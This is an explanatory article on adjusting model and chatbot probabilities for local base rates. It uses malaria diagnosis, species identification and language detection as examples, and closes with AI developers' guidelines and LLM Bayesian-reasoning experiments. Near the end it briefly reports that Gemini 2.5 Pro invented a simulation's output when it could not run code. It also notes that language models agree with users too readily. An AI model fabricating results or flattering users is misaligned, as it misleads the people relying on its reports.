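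The correction needs the old base rate as well as the new one. If only 10% of the patients in the training records had malaria, an output of 60% implies much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ÷ (1/9) = 13.5. The right answer at the 5% clinic is then about 42%. A user who types "5% of our patients have malaria" has supplied only the new base rate. Looking up the source of the training data may not reveal the old one, because developers often add extra copies of rare cases so that a model learns to recognise them.

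### When the old base rate is unknown

Developers can find a conventional classifier's training base rate by counting the labels in its training set, but a language model learns from general text, which has no such labels. The usual substitute is the model's implicit prior, which is the average of its predictions over a collection of unlabelled cases. If its probabilities of malaria for 1,000 feverish patients average 12%, its implicit prior for malaria is 12%. The justification is that a calibrated model's average prediction equals the true share of cases in the population it was calibrated on.

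Sometimes the new base rate is unknown too. Saerens and colleagues (2002) showed how to estimate it from unlabelled local cases with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step corrects every prediction using the current estimate of the local rate. The second averages the corrected predictions to get the next estimate.

Suppose a model was trained at 30% prevalence and its only input is the result of the earlier malaria test, which has 95% sensitivity and specificity. It outputs 89.1% after a positive result and 2.2% after a negative one. At a new clinic, 95 of 1,000 patients test positive. The true prevalence there is 5%, but the model isn't given that figure.

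| Round | Assumed local rate | After a positive test | After a negative test | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 89.1% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 59.2% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 0.3% | 5.5% |

Further rounds bring the estimate down to 5%, where a positive test means a 50% chance of malaria. The method has found the local prevalence without any confirmed diagnoses, but it still depends on the training prevalence. If someone wrongly enters that as 10% instead of 30%, the local estimate settles at 10.7% and the probability of malaria after a positive test at 90%, about the same as the uncorrected model's output.

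EM also treats the model's probabilities as accurate, but modern neural networks are often overconfident. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) therefore first calibrate the model on labelled cases that it was not trained on. A common technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number to reduce its confidence. They found that this can leave the average predictions different from the true class frequencies, so they also add a separate constant to each class's score. Then they run EM, using the average calibrated prediction as the old base rate.

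They prove that when the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, EM correctly reports no shift only if the old base rate is set to the model's average prediction. They also prove that the function EM maximises has no local maxima lower than the global one, where EM could get stuck. In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans, the combination beat two methods that use a classifier's error rates.

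Those rival methods extend the algebra that turned a share of positive malaria tests into a true prevalence, and they can produce impossible answers. If a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes assigns every case in a small batch to the first class, the algebra gives frequencies of 133% for that class and −33% for the other. Sipka and colleagues restrict the estimate to possible values, and in most of their experiments the restricted method did better than EM with bias-corrected calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) also reports better results than EM on digits and small photographs. Its method counts the labels of the most confident predictions first, then adds the doubtful cases one at a time, updating the estimated base rate as it goes. It needs a weaker form of calibration than EM but still requires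 a fairly accurate classifier.

All of these methods need a batch of local cases, which a hospital has if it runs a model on thousands of patients. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a single patient has no such batch, so the new base rate can only come from her, and the model's developers would have to measure the old one.

### A test on models that choose between options

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tries the implicit prior on a new kind of model. Typed decision models take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option, rather than writing text. The researchers tested a commercial model, Jev, and two open ones, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. They also tested the general language models that the open two are built on, and two classifiers trained on each task.

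The five datasets covered requests to a virtual assistant, commands to a home assistant, the sentiment of financial news, hateful or offensive posts, and types of question. To simulate prior shift, the researchers resampled the test examples to make some classes more common and others rarer, without changing the examples within each class. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into 15 confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They specified 35 statistical tests before the main analysis, including five of whether EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's calibration error under shift.

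It did so on two datasets, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. The effects on the other three were not statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. On both assistant datasets, Jev was already well calibrated and had little room for improvement.

The table shows Jev's average calibration error, in percentage points, under several corrections. The averages come from a separate set of 200 simulated shifts, so the gains differ a little from those in the formal tests.

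| Correction | Financial news | Hate speech | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 8.9 | 25.4 | 4.9 |
| EM with the true old class frequencies | 17.2 | 35.2 | 5.1 |
| True new class frequencies supplied | 6.3 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Calibration on labelled cases, then EM | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The fourth row is closest to the case where a user states an accurate local base rate. Knowing the true frequencies helped more than estimating them, but on hate speech two thirds of the error remained. Labelled cases removed most of it, even though they came from before the shift.

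Labels helped so much more because most of the error did not come from the shift. Jev's calibration error on hate speech was 27.9 points before any resampling. It gave at least 90% confidence to 45.5% of the posts and was right about only 67.4% of those. Prior correction multiplies each class's probability by a factor that is the same for every example, so it can't fix general overconfidence. It also can't raise a probability of zero, which Jev gave to the correct answer in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

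In the third row, correcting from the true old frequencies gave worse results than no correction on financial news and hate speech. All three decision models over-predicted hate speech, giving it an average probability of 44–58% when it made up 30.9% of the examples. If EM starts from the true 30.9%, it wrongly treats this bias as a change in the base rate and adjusts for it. The old base rate in the formula has to be the one built into the model's answers, which is the training prevalence for a well-calibrated model and the implicit prior for a biased one. Someone who corrected a chatbot's malaria estimates using published global prevalence as the old rate would risk the same mistake.

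Another way to estimate a model's expectations is to give it an input with no content. Iqbal and colleagues replaced the text with "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder, then divided the model's probabilities for real texts by those it gave for these inputs. On financial news, this raised Jev's calibration error under shift from 10.7 to 47.2 points, so a model's answers to empty inputs are evidently a poor measure of the base rate it applies to real texts.

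The average effect of the shifts was small, partly because the researchers centred them on the original frequencies, but single shifts could have much larger effects. With a confidence cut-off set to keep 80% of answers, one shift on hate speech raised the error rate among the answers Jev kept by 22 percentage points. Because the simulation changed only the class frequencies, the assumption behind prior correction was certain to hold, so Iqbal and colleagues describe their results as an optimistic case.

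### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that each class looks the same everywhere. Malaria patients at the new clinic must have the same mix of symptoms and test results as malaria patients in the training data, and patients without malaria must likewise match those without malaria in the training data. Local differences in test accuracy, such as those caused by missing parasite genes in Malawi, violate this assumption.

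The assumption is most plausible when the label causes the features. Alexandari and colleagues use the example of an outbreak, in which the disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms as before. The assumption fails when the features cause the label. For example, a model might predict malaria only from whether people sleep under a mosquito net, with a 10% risk for those who do and 40% for those who don't. Half of the people in its training data used nets, so the prevalence was 25%. In a new district, 90% use nets and the prevalence is 13%.

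Nets protect each sleeper as well as before, so the model's answers of 10% with a net and 40% without are still right. Its average output in the new district already matches the true prevalence of 13%, so it needs no correction. Applying the formula anyway, with 25% as the old rate and 13% as the new one, cuts the 40% to 23% and the 10% to about 5%. The average then falls below 7%, about half the true prevalence.

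Medical records usually contain both kinds of feature. A patient's age, the season and the use of nets affect the risk of malaria, while fever and positive tests are effects of the disease. If prevalence differs between two districts only because of net use, and the model's inputs include net use, the correction counts the effect of nets twice. If the districts also differ in something missing from the inputs, such as how many mosquitoes carry the parasite, the output still needs some correction, but less than the full ratio of base rates implies.

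A similar error occurs when the model has already used the patient's location. Suppose a language model's average estimate for feverish patients is 5%, and it correctly raises its estimate to 25% when it reads that a patient is at a particular rural clinic. If the surrounding software then applies a local prevalence of 25% with 5% as the old rate, the answer becomes 68%. This counts the location twice, just as the fever could be counted twice, but the error may go unnoticed because a model can infer where a patient lives from place names, local languages and drug names. The software could hide such details from the model, which is difficult, or measure the old base rate on cases that contain the same clues. The second approach would give an old rate of 25%, so the answer would remain 25%.

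### Species identification from photographs and places

Some systems use one model for the evidence and another for the place. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona, 2019) describes such a system for photographs of plants and animals. One network estimates the probability of each species from the image, another estimates it from the longitude, latitude and date, and the system multiplies the two estimates. For example, the European toad and the spiny toad look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe, so a photograph's location can distinguish them when the image alone can't.

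This is the prior-shift formula with all the old base rates set equal, so dividing by them makes no difference. If the image classifier saw some species far more often than others in training, the multiplication leaves that old base rate in the result. The method also assumes that, once the species is known, the image holds no further information about the place. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph's background may break this assumption. A classifier that has learned to associate a species with desert sand has already used some of the location information that the second network supplies.

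The method worked well despite both problems. On a 2018 collection of 8,142 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7%. Location still helped with a stronger image classifier that used larger pictures, raising accuracy from 66.2% to 77.5%. On a 2017 collection the gain was smaller, from 63.3% to 69.6%. On 100 categories of everyday objects, such as iPods, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 50.7%, because most of these objects are found in much the same places.

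The location network learned from records of where people had photographed each species, which don't include confirmed absences. Mac Aodha and colleagues trained it to treat a species as absent wherever nobody had reported it. They call this a very strong assumption, but it lets the network rule out wrong answers aggressively. The resulting base rates describe photographs rather than animals, and the photographers were concentrated in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Photographs may be the right reference class for identifying the next picture a volunteer uploads, but they are the wrong one for estimating how many toads live in a valley.

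*Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (Cole, Van Horn and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the location model to 47,375 species using 35.5 million iNaturalist observations. iNaturalist now runs its own version, the Geomodel, which covers about 80,000 species and weights its image classifier's suggestions. iNaturalist reports that version 2.7 made the top suggestion about 4% more accurate than the previous method, which divided the world into one-degree squares. For a later release, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa* gives an average accuracy of 89.1%, but only in the 60s for Africa. A shortage of African photographs could explain the gap, since it would weaken both the image classifier and the Geomodel.

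Correcting for local base rates can hide the right answer when an animal or plant is outside its expected range. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the site by default suggests only species that both resemble the photograph and occur nearby, and drops the second condition only if no lookalike lives there. The default list therefore omits the correct species whenever the Geomodel predicts a similar species nearby but not the correct one. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* describes an introduced population of Italian cave salamanders in Germany. Users had recorded it more than 60 times, but the Geomodel still marked each sighting as not expected nearby.

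The Geomodel also makes the opposite error. A user in a 2026 forum thread, *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, complains that the model predicts the Eurasian eagle-owl across large parts of the United States, thousands of kilometres from its native range.

Such failures barely lower average accuracy because few sightings are out of range, though some of those sightings matter a great deal, such as the first record of an invasive species. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (2024) reports a small further gain in accuracy from replacing graded probabilities with yes-or-no range maps, but these maps are more likely to exclude a species that has just begun to spread. A better use of low Geomodel scores is to flag unusual sightings for people to check, which iNaturalist also does. When a photograph strongly suggests one species and the local base rate strongly suggests another,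 the cause may be a misidentification, a wrong location or a discovery, and a single blended probability would hide the conflict.

### The case for local priors in language identification

Software that detects a text's language faces the same problem with thousands of classes. In *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have wrongly treated language detection as depending only on the text. The paper includes no experiments, but its arithmetic shows how poorly a global base rate can work for a small language.

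Suppose English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language makes up one part in a million. A short message is 100 times more probable under the rare language than under English. Multiplying by the global base rates still makes English 4,000 times more likely. In a chat group where people use the two languages equally often, the rare language would be 100 times more likely. It remains the more likely language as long as the group writes more than one message in it for every 100 in English.

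Developers have tried to help rare languages by giving them extra weight in training, which in effect raises their base rate everywhere, but no single base rate suits both the whole web and the chat group. Dent and colleagues show this by revisiting a calculation by Caswell and colleagues (2020), in which a classifier run on 100 billion web pages finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language. It wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other pages, but that amounts to 10 million false positives, so only about one in a thousand of the documents it flags is in the rare language.

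Dent and colleagues propose leaving the text model unchanged and replacing the global base rate with a local one when the software runs, using clues such as the document's source, the user's language settings or earlier messages in the conversation. This is simplest with older classifiers that model each language separately, because their output is a likelihood and has no old base rate to remove. Newer classifiers learn the boundaries between all languages at once, and their output mixes the likelihood with the old base rate. A language model's answers about diseases have the same drawback.

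A system can apply the local base rate as a hard gate or a soft one. A hard gate removes every language that seems implausible in the setting and treats the rest as equally likely. A soft gate favours the plausible languages but leaves the others a small probability. The hard gate prevents more false alarms, but it can rule out the correct answer, as a species filter does when it hides the salamander. With a soft gate, a long enough message in an unexpected language can still overcome a base rate of one in a thousand, but a hard gate sets that rate to zero, so no amount of text can overcome it.

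Existing software sets the base rate of many languages to zero everywhere by leaving them out of the languages it can identify. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and an active online revival movement, including groups where most messages are in Creole or English. When Dent and colleagues entered a sentence in Louisiana Creole into Google Translate, it identified the language as Bambara, which is spoken in West Africa. Users could choose a different language, but only one the system already supported. An accurate figure for how often a group writes in Louisiana Creole would not have helped, because the software could not select that language.

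## How far to trust a figure the user supplies

The corrections described so far treat the new base rate as exact, but a figure that a nurse types into a chat has some error. She may have counted too few patients, or she may be repeating a number that a colleague misremembered. A model can weight her figure, like any other evidence, by how likely it is to be right. Chance affects even a careful count, but the model can estimate by how much from the number of patients counted. Mistakes about whom to count, or how, are harder to allow for because counting more patients doesn't remove them.

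### Small counts and large ones

Suppose the model's learned prior for malaria in feverish patients is 5%, and the nurse reports that 12 of her last 60 feverish patients had it, which is 20%. A standard way to combine the two is to treat the prior as if it were also a count. If the model's expectation is worth 40 patients, it is equivalent to having already seen 2 cases in 40. Adding the nurse's 12 in 60 gives 14 cases in 100, or 14%. In general:

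estimate = (m × k + x) / (k + n)

Here m is the learned prior, k is the number of patients the prior counts as, and x is the number of cases among n local patients. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial rule. It follows from Bayes' rule if the model's uncertainty about the clinic's true rate is described by a beta distribution, which is one of a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 1.

If the nurse had instead counted 120 cases in 600 patients, the reported rate would still be 20%, but the estimate would be 122/640, or 19%. Pulling a local rate towards a broader average is called shrinkage, and its effect gets smaller as the local count grows. The nurse's data get 60% of the weight with 60 patients and 94% with 600. The larger count also narrows the probable range for the clinic's true rate from about 8–21% to 16–22%.

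The answer also depends on how many patients the prior is worth.

| Weight of the 5% prior | After 12 cases in 60 | After 120 cases in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patients | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| 40 patients | 14.0% | 19.1% |
| 400 patients | 7.0% | 14.0% |

The less true rates vary between clinics, the more weight the prior should have. If almost every clinic had a rate near 5%, a count of 12 in 60 would mostly reflect chance. Under the beta distribution, a weight of 40 implies that clinics' true rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, and that fewer than one clinic in 500 has a rate of 20% or more. That range is too narrow for much of Africa. Both health centres in Dolisie had rates above 20%, and Ghana's regional rates varied about tenfold. For a clinic in such a region, the model should give its 5% much less weight or start from a different figure.

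Bradley Efron and Carl Morris demonstrated shrinkage in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each to predict the players' averages for the rest of the season. Pulling each average most of the way towards the group's mean cut the total squared error to less than a third. It barely helped with the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, whose average of .400 shrank to a prediction of .294, while he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Similarly, shrinkage reduces the total error over many clinics, but it may do little for a clinic with a truly exceptional malaria rate and can even increase the error there, especially when the count is small.

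### Doubts about the source

A large count doesn't help if someone counted the wrong thing. Suppose the nurse reports 20% without details, and the model gives the report a 70% chance of being sound, meaning an accurate rate for the right patients. If the report is unsound, the model falls back on its own 5%. The blended figure is:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%

If the nurse gives a count, the model can apply shrinkage first and then adjust for doubt about the source. With 12 cases in 60, shrinkage gives an estimate of 14%, and the doubt lowers it to 11.3%. With 120 cases in 600, the same two steps give 14.8%. So past a certain point, a bigger sample helps less than a better reason to believe the report.

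For a single patient, the 15.5% can go straight into Bayes' rule, and a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises it to 78%. Calculating the two answers separately, 83% and 50%, and averaging them with weights of 70% and 30% gives 73%, which is too low. A positive result is more likely at a clinic where malaria is common, so it also raises the chance that the nurse's report is sound from 70% to 85%.

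The calculation assumes that an unsound report contains no information, which is often too pessimistic. If the nurse gave the rate among patients sent for a test, she overstated the rate among everyone with a fever. But if the rate is high among tested patients, it is probably fairly high among everyone with a fever too. Where possible, converting her figure to a rate for all patients with a fever works better than discounting it.

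### Why an implausible figure deserves less trust

The 70% should depend on the number the user gives. Sound reports follow the true rates at clinics, but unsound ones can fall almost anywhere because they include typing errors and wild guesses. A figure that few clinics could have is therefore more likely to be a mistake.

Suppose 70% of all the malaria rates that users type are sound. If 10% of clinics have a true rate near 20%, and 10% of unsound reports also happen to fall near 20%, a report of 20% is still 70% likely to be sound. Now suppose a user reports 80%. If only 0.2% of clinics have a rate near that, while 8% of unsound reports do, the chance that this report is sound is:

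(0.7 × 0.002) / (0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.08) = 5.5%

The blended figure is then about 9%. A report of 80% should move the model's estimate less than a report of 20% does.

This reasoning can fail if the model has too narrow an idea of what is plausible. A 5% prior worth 40 patients implies that only 1.4% of clinics have rates between 15% and 25%. If 10% of unsound reports fall in that range, trust in a report of 20% drops from 70% to 24%, and the blended figure drops to 8.6%. The model would then discount an accurate report because the clinic is unlike those in its training text, even though local figures are most useful for such clinics. The model should therefore judge plausibility by the full range of rates found in that kind of place. When a figure seems surprising, asking the user about it is better than ignoring it.

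### Details that make a figure more credible

"Malaria is about 20% here" and "12 of the 60 patients with fever we tested by microscopy in the first half of June" give the same rate, but the second deserves much more trust. The count lets the model adjust the rate toward a prior estimate, with a larger adjustment for a smaller sample. It also sometimes exposes an error. For example, a reported rate of 24% among 60 patients must be wrong, because 14 cases make 23% and 15 make 25%. The date shows whether a rainy-season figure is being applied in the dry season. The description of the patients shows which group the rate applies to.

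How a rate was measured matters as much as which population it describes. Microscopy and rapid tests gave very different rates for the same people in Lilongwe, so a user who doesn't name the test could be reporting either rate.

Someone who invents a rate can also invent these details. But many mistaken figures come from people honestly repeating a number they heard. They usually can't say how many patients it covers, so asking for the count is a fair way to identify these cases. A citation is weaker protection than it seems, because a paper can contain errors in its own rates, as the study of two Malawian health centres does for the rainy season.

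Developers could estimate the 70% by comparing users' figures with clinic records, separately for figures based on a count and those that aren't. Without such data, any exact discount is a guess, but the arithmetic still shows whether the advice would be different at 50% or 90%.

### Trusting someone's data without trusting their reasoning

In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished deferring to a database-expert, who has more information than you, from deferring to an analyst-expert, who is better at judging what information implies but may know no more than you. Hall was discussing why beliefs should follow objective chances, but the distinction also applies to ordinary advisers. A clerk who has kept a clinic's register for ten years is a database-expert on its malaria rate, while a visiting statistician who has never seen the register could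 be the better analyst.

These reasons call for different kinds of deference. If the clerk knows everything you know and more, and reasons well enough, you can adopt the clerk's probability. With the statistician, you first have to share your own evidence and ask what probability it supports, because the statistician's existing opinion doesn't account for what only you know.

The nurse is usually a database-expert on her clinic, but that doesn't make her an analyst-expert on test results. Suppose she writes that 20% of her feverish patients have malaria, that the test is 95% accurate, and that a patient who tested positive therefore has a 95% chance of malaria. The model can accept her 20% but reject her conclusion and answer 83%. The clinicians whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed made the same mistake about the imaginary disease, even though the question stated its prevalence.

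A model can accept a user's count without accepting the user's conclusion, but the two aren't always easy to separate. Every count involves some analysis, because someone decided who had a fever, whom to test and which results to call malaria. "Twelve slides showed parasites" involves less analysis than "20% of our patients have malaria", which assumes that the parasites caused the illness. When a figure depends on a judgment like that, the model needs to ask about the judgment too.

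A user's conclusion can also be evidence. If the nurse says "this one looks like malaria", she may be responding to things she can see in the patient but hasn't typed, or couldn't put into words. The model can treat her opinion as a finding with its own likelihood ratio. If she says this about 60% of patients who have malaria and 20% of those who don't, the ratio is 3, and her opinion raises the probability of malaria from a base rate of 20% to 43%. But if her opinion rests on the fever and on knowing that malaria is common, the model has already used both facts and would be counting them twice.

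The separation also assumes that the model is the better analyst, which isn't always true. GPT-4 greatly overrated a positive stress test, and in the urinary infection case it seems to have missed something some clinicians noticed. Current models may well do better, but a user's disagreement is still a reason for a model to check its reasoning, especially when the user can point to the step that looks wrong.

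### The case for taking the user's word

The nurse works at the clinic, so she knows whether the rains have started and whether the last month has been unusual. The model's expectation comes from text about other places, much of it years old, so "correcting" her figure towards that expectation seems to put worse evidence ahead of better. Full deference also lets her predict what the model will do with her number.

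This argument is strong when the nurse has counted. With 600 patients, a model that fully accepts her 20% and one that shrinks it to 19% will almost never give different advice. The argument is weaker when she works at the clinic but hasn't kept count, because a busy nurse may remember severe cases better than mild ones. The Istanbul doctors likewise saw local patients every day but usually lacked current prevalence figures.

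Old, general data can also show how much rates usually vary between clinics, which a single clinic's count cannot. If "a quarter of our patients" means one of the four she saw last Tuesday, deferring fully to her figure gives an estimate of 25%. The beta-binomial rule gives 7% with a prior equivalent to 40 patients, and 11% with a prior equivalent to only 10.

### The case for doubting it

People misremember figures, and they sometimes report what they would like to be true. The head of a clinic has a reason to understate the local malaria rate if the clinic has a target for reducing it, and to overstate the rate if the clinic receives drugs according to its caseload. Some users also lie, as when a person who wants antibiotics claims that half the sore throats in town are strep. The model can't check any of this from inside a conversation, and tests show that language models tend to agree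 with users too readily. A developer might conclude that a model should use only figures it can trace to a reliable source.

Ordinary error doesn't justify ignoring a user's figure, because the AI can discount the figure instead. Ignoring it is right only if it carries no information, and the learned prior that would replace it is unverified too. If the figure may be wishful, the discount should depend on which result the person reporting it would prefer. When the head has a target for keeping the rate low, a low figure from them deserves less trust than a high one, which they have nothing to gain by reporting.

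Manipulation is more serious, but models and doctors already have to rely on what patients say about their symptoms, and being able to lie about the base rate as well gives a liar only limited new power. Claiming a base rate of 20% instead of 5% multiplies the estimated odds of malaria by 4.75. A measured fever multiplied the odds by about 3.3 in the Malawian data, so falsely claiming one would raise the estimated odds by the same factor. If the answer affects only the person asking, a liar mostly gets worse advice about their own health.

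That reply doesn't cover cases where someone else bears the harm. If an insurer's software uses a model to decide which claims to investigate, whoever supplies the fraud rate can affect thousands of customers. A figure in a web page or document that the model retrieves may not come from the user. In both cases, the developer should require a source that the system can check, and should record which base rate it used. The nurse asking about one patient doesn't need the same scrutiny.

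### When to ask

The model doesn't need to decide how far to trust a figure if every plausible value leads to the same advice. Suppose the nurse should treat a patient whose probability of malaria is above 30%. The model's learned prior is 5%, and the nurse says 20%. With no other evidence about the patient, both figures are below the threshold, so the advice is not to treat for malaria.

| Evidence for malaria | At a base rate of 5% | At a base rate of 20% | Does the figure decide? |
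|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 4 | 17% | 50% | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio of 19 | 50% | 83% | No |

With the stronger evidence, both answers are above the 30% threshold, so the nurse should treat the patient and the model has no reason to question her about prevalence. When the evidence is weaker, one answer is above the threshold and the other is below it, so it matters where she got her 20% figure.

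A model can find the turning point by dividing the odds at the treatment threshold by the likelihood ratio. A threshold of 30% means odds of 3/7. Dividing by 4 gives odds of about 0.107, or a base rate of just under 10%, while dividing by 19 gives a base rate of about 2%. The model should consider asking only if the turning point lies inside the range of base rates it finds plausible. That range may extend beyond the two figures under discussion. If the clinic's dry-season rate could be 1%, the decision is still uncertain even with the stronger evidence.

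Asking also has to be worth the delay. Suppose the weaker evidence is a positive result from a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the nurse's report again has a 70% chance of being sound. If the model doesn't ask, it uses the blended base rate of 15.5%, gets a 42% chance of malaria, and recommends treatment. Given the positive result, there is still a 24% chance that the report is unsound and treatment is a mistake. Under the Pauker and Kassirer formula, a question that settled the matter would be worth about a tenth of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. That easily justifies a ten-second question about a risky drug, but not sending the nurse to search last year's records while a feverish child waits.

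The model should ask a question whose answer could change its estimate, such as "Is that 20% of everyone with a fever, or of those you tested?", rather than "Are you sure?", which will usually get a yes. If the nurse doesn't know, the model should give its best answer and state its assumptions. An agent working without supervision may have nobody to ask, so its developer has to decide in advance which actions it can take based on an unverified figure.

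### Showing both figures

When the base rate matters and nobody can confirm it, the model can give the answer under each figure. For the weaker test, the nurse's rate of 20% makes malaria 50% likely, which favours treatment, while a rate of 5% makes it 17% likely, which doesn't. The model could give her both results and include the local rate at which the advice changes, about 10%. She may not know whether the true rate is 15% or 20%, but she only needs to be certain that it is above 10% to decide on treatment.

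The model should label the two figures differently. The nurse's 20% is a report about her clinic, and the model should repeat what she said about its source. The 5% is the model's general expectation, and calling it "the normal rate" would make it sound like a count. If the model gave only the blended 15.5%, the nurse couldn't tell that it had discounted her figure, so she couldn't object.

Showing both isn't always helpful. After the stronger test, a nurse deciding whether to treat gains little from seeing both 50% and 83%, because the patient needs treatment at either rate. The model can tell her that and give only the 83%, with the figure it is based on. A long list of scenarios would also leave her to do the weighing she asked for help with.

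### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that most foreseeable failures come from models with bad values, too little wisdom or too little knowledge, including knowledge of their context. A local base rate is part of that context. It also says Claude should give "appropriate trust and weight" to the people involved in a conversation and, by default, treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the document suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would work best overall. Applying this to the nurse's message raises the earlier question of what share of such reports are sound.

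The constitution also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own "life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. How to treat the patient is the nurse's decision, subject to her clinic's rules. The malaria rate is a matter of fact, so respecting her decisions doesn't require the model to believe her number. Askell and colleagues warn against merely pleasing the user, but also against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A model that refuses to calculate anything from an unverified rate would be making the second mistake. They generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, except where errors would be severe or where the lack of a firm rule would invite manipulation.

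OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of October 29, 2026, which is meant to help models use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. A malaria rate is neither an intention nor a preference, so applying the section to one takes some interpretation.

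Much of what OpenAI's Model Spec says about memory also applies to base rates that a user supplies. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that the model should weigh the usefulness of context against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it. When something is unclear or an action could have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. Checking takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, and the same is true of asking about a surprising base rate. Under the Spec, the model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Similarly, a chatbot with memory shouldn't keep using a rainy-season malaria rate in the dry season.

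日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article comparing the new Model Spec with the previous version, adds that the model must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. "Twelve of 60" is what the nurse said, while "malaria is always common there" would be the model's inference. The article also describes a user who once asked for help resisting impulse orders of sweets and now wants a lava cake. Under the Spec, placing the order without comment and refusing it are both violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception.

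The Spec also warns that a model undermines people's agency when it "privately decides" what they really want, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT can raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Silently replacing the nurse's 20% with 15.5% comes close to privately deciding for her, and showing her both figures avoids this.

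Deferring to everything she says wouldn't satisfy the Spec either. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to OpenAI's release notes, another update in 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". An unsourced malaria rate may be an unsupported premise and still be correct, so it calls for a different response from a plain falsehood.

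These documents describe intentions, and both companies say their models don't always live up to them. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers and so teaching little about difficult cases. Changed bank details are an easy case, because almost anyone would check them before paying. A plausible but unsourced 20% is harder, because the right response depends on the strength of the test and the treatment threshold as well as on how far to trust the nurse.

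## What language models do with a stated base rate

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines describe how a model should treat what a user tells it. In experiments on what models do in practice, researchers have rarely given a model a plain local prevalence like the nurse's 20%. They have more often given it an earlier risk estimate, described the kind of clinic it is working in, or changed the town where the patient lives.

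To use a base rate, a model has to decide that the figure belongs in the calculation and then calculate correctly with it. A model that does the arithmetic perfectly could still answer the nurse using its own 5%, because it treated her 20% as background information.

### Calculating with a given figure

For models that can work step by step, the calculation is now the easier part. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces a set of puzzles called ProteinWorld. Each puzzle lists eight invented classes of protein, a starting probability for each class, and the formulas that link the classes to the results of six possible experiments. After each result, the model must give new probabilities for all eight classes. Because the names and numbers are made up, a model has no expectations from its training that could compete with the stated probabilities.

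Five open models all did badly when they first answered without writing out any reasoning. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing. When the models also chose which experiment to run next, their final probability for the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program.

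Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. With it on, their answers were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors made after the models had set up Bayes' rule correctly. The models also often rechecked a correct answer at great length.

A harder version of the puzzles has no exact formula, so solving it requires a computer simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it made up the simulation's output. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its answers were again close to the Bayesian program's. A malaria calculation is much simpler than either version. GPT-4 could already do that kind of calculation in 2023, as its answers about the imaginary disease showed.

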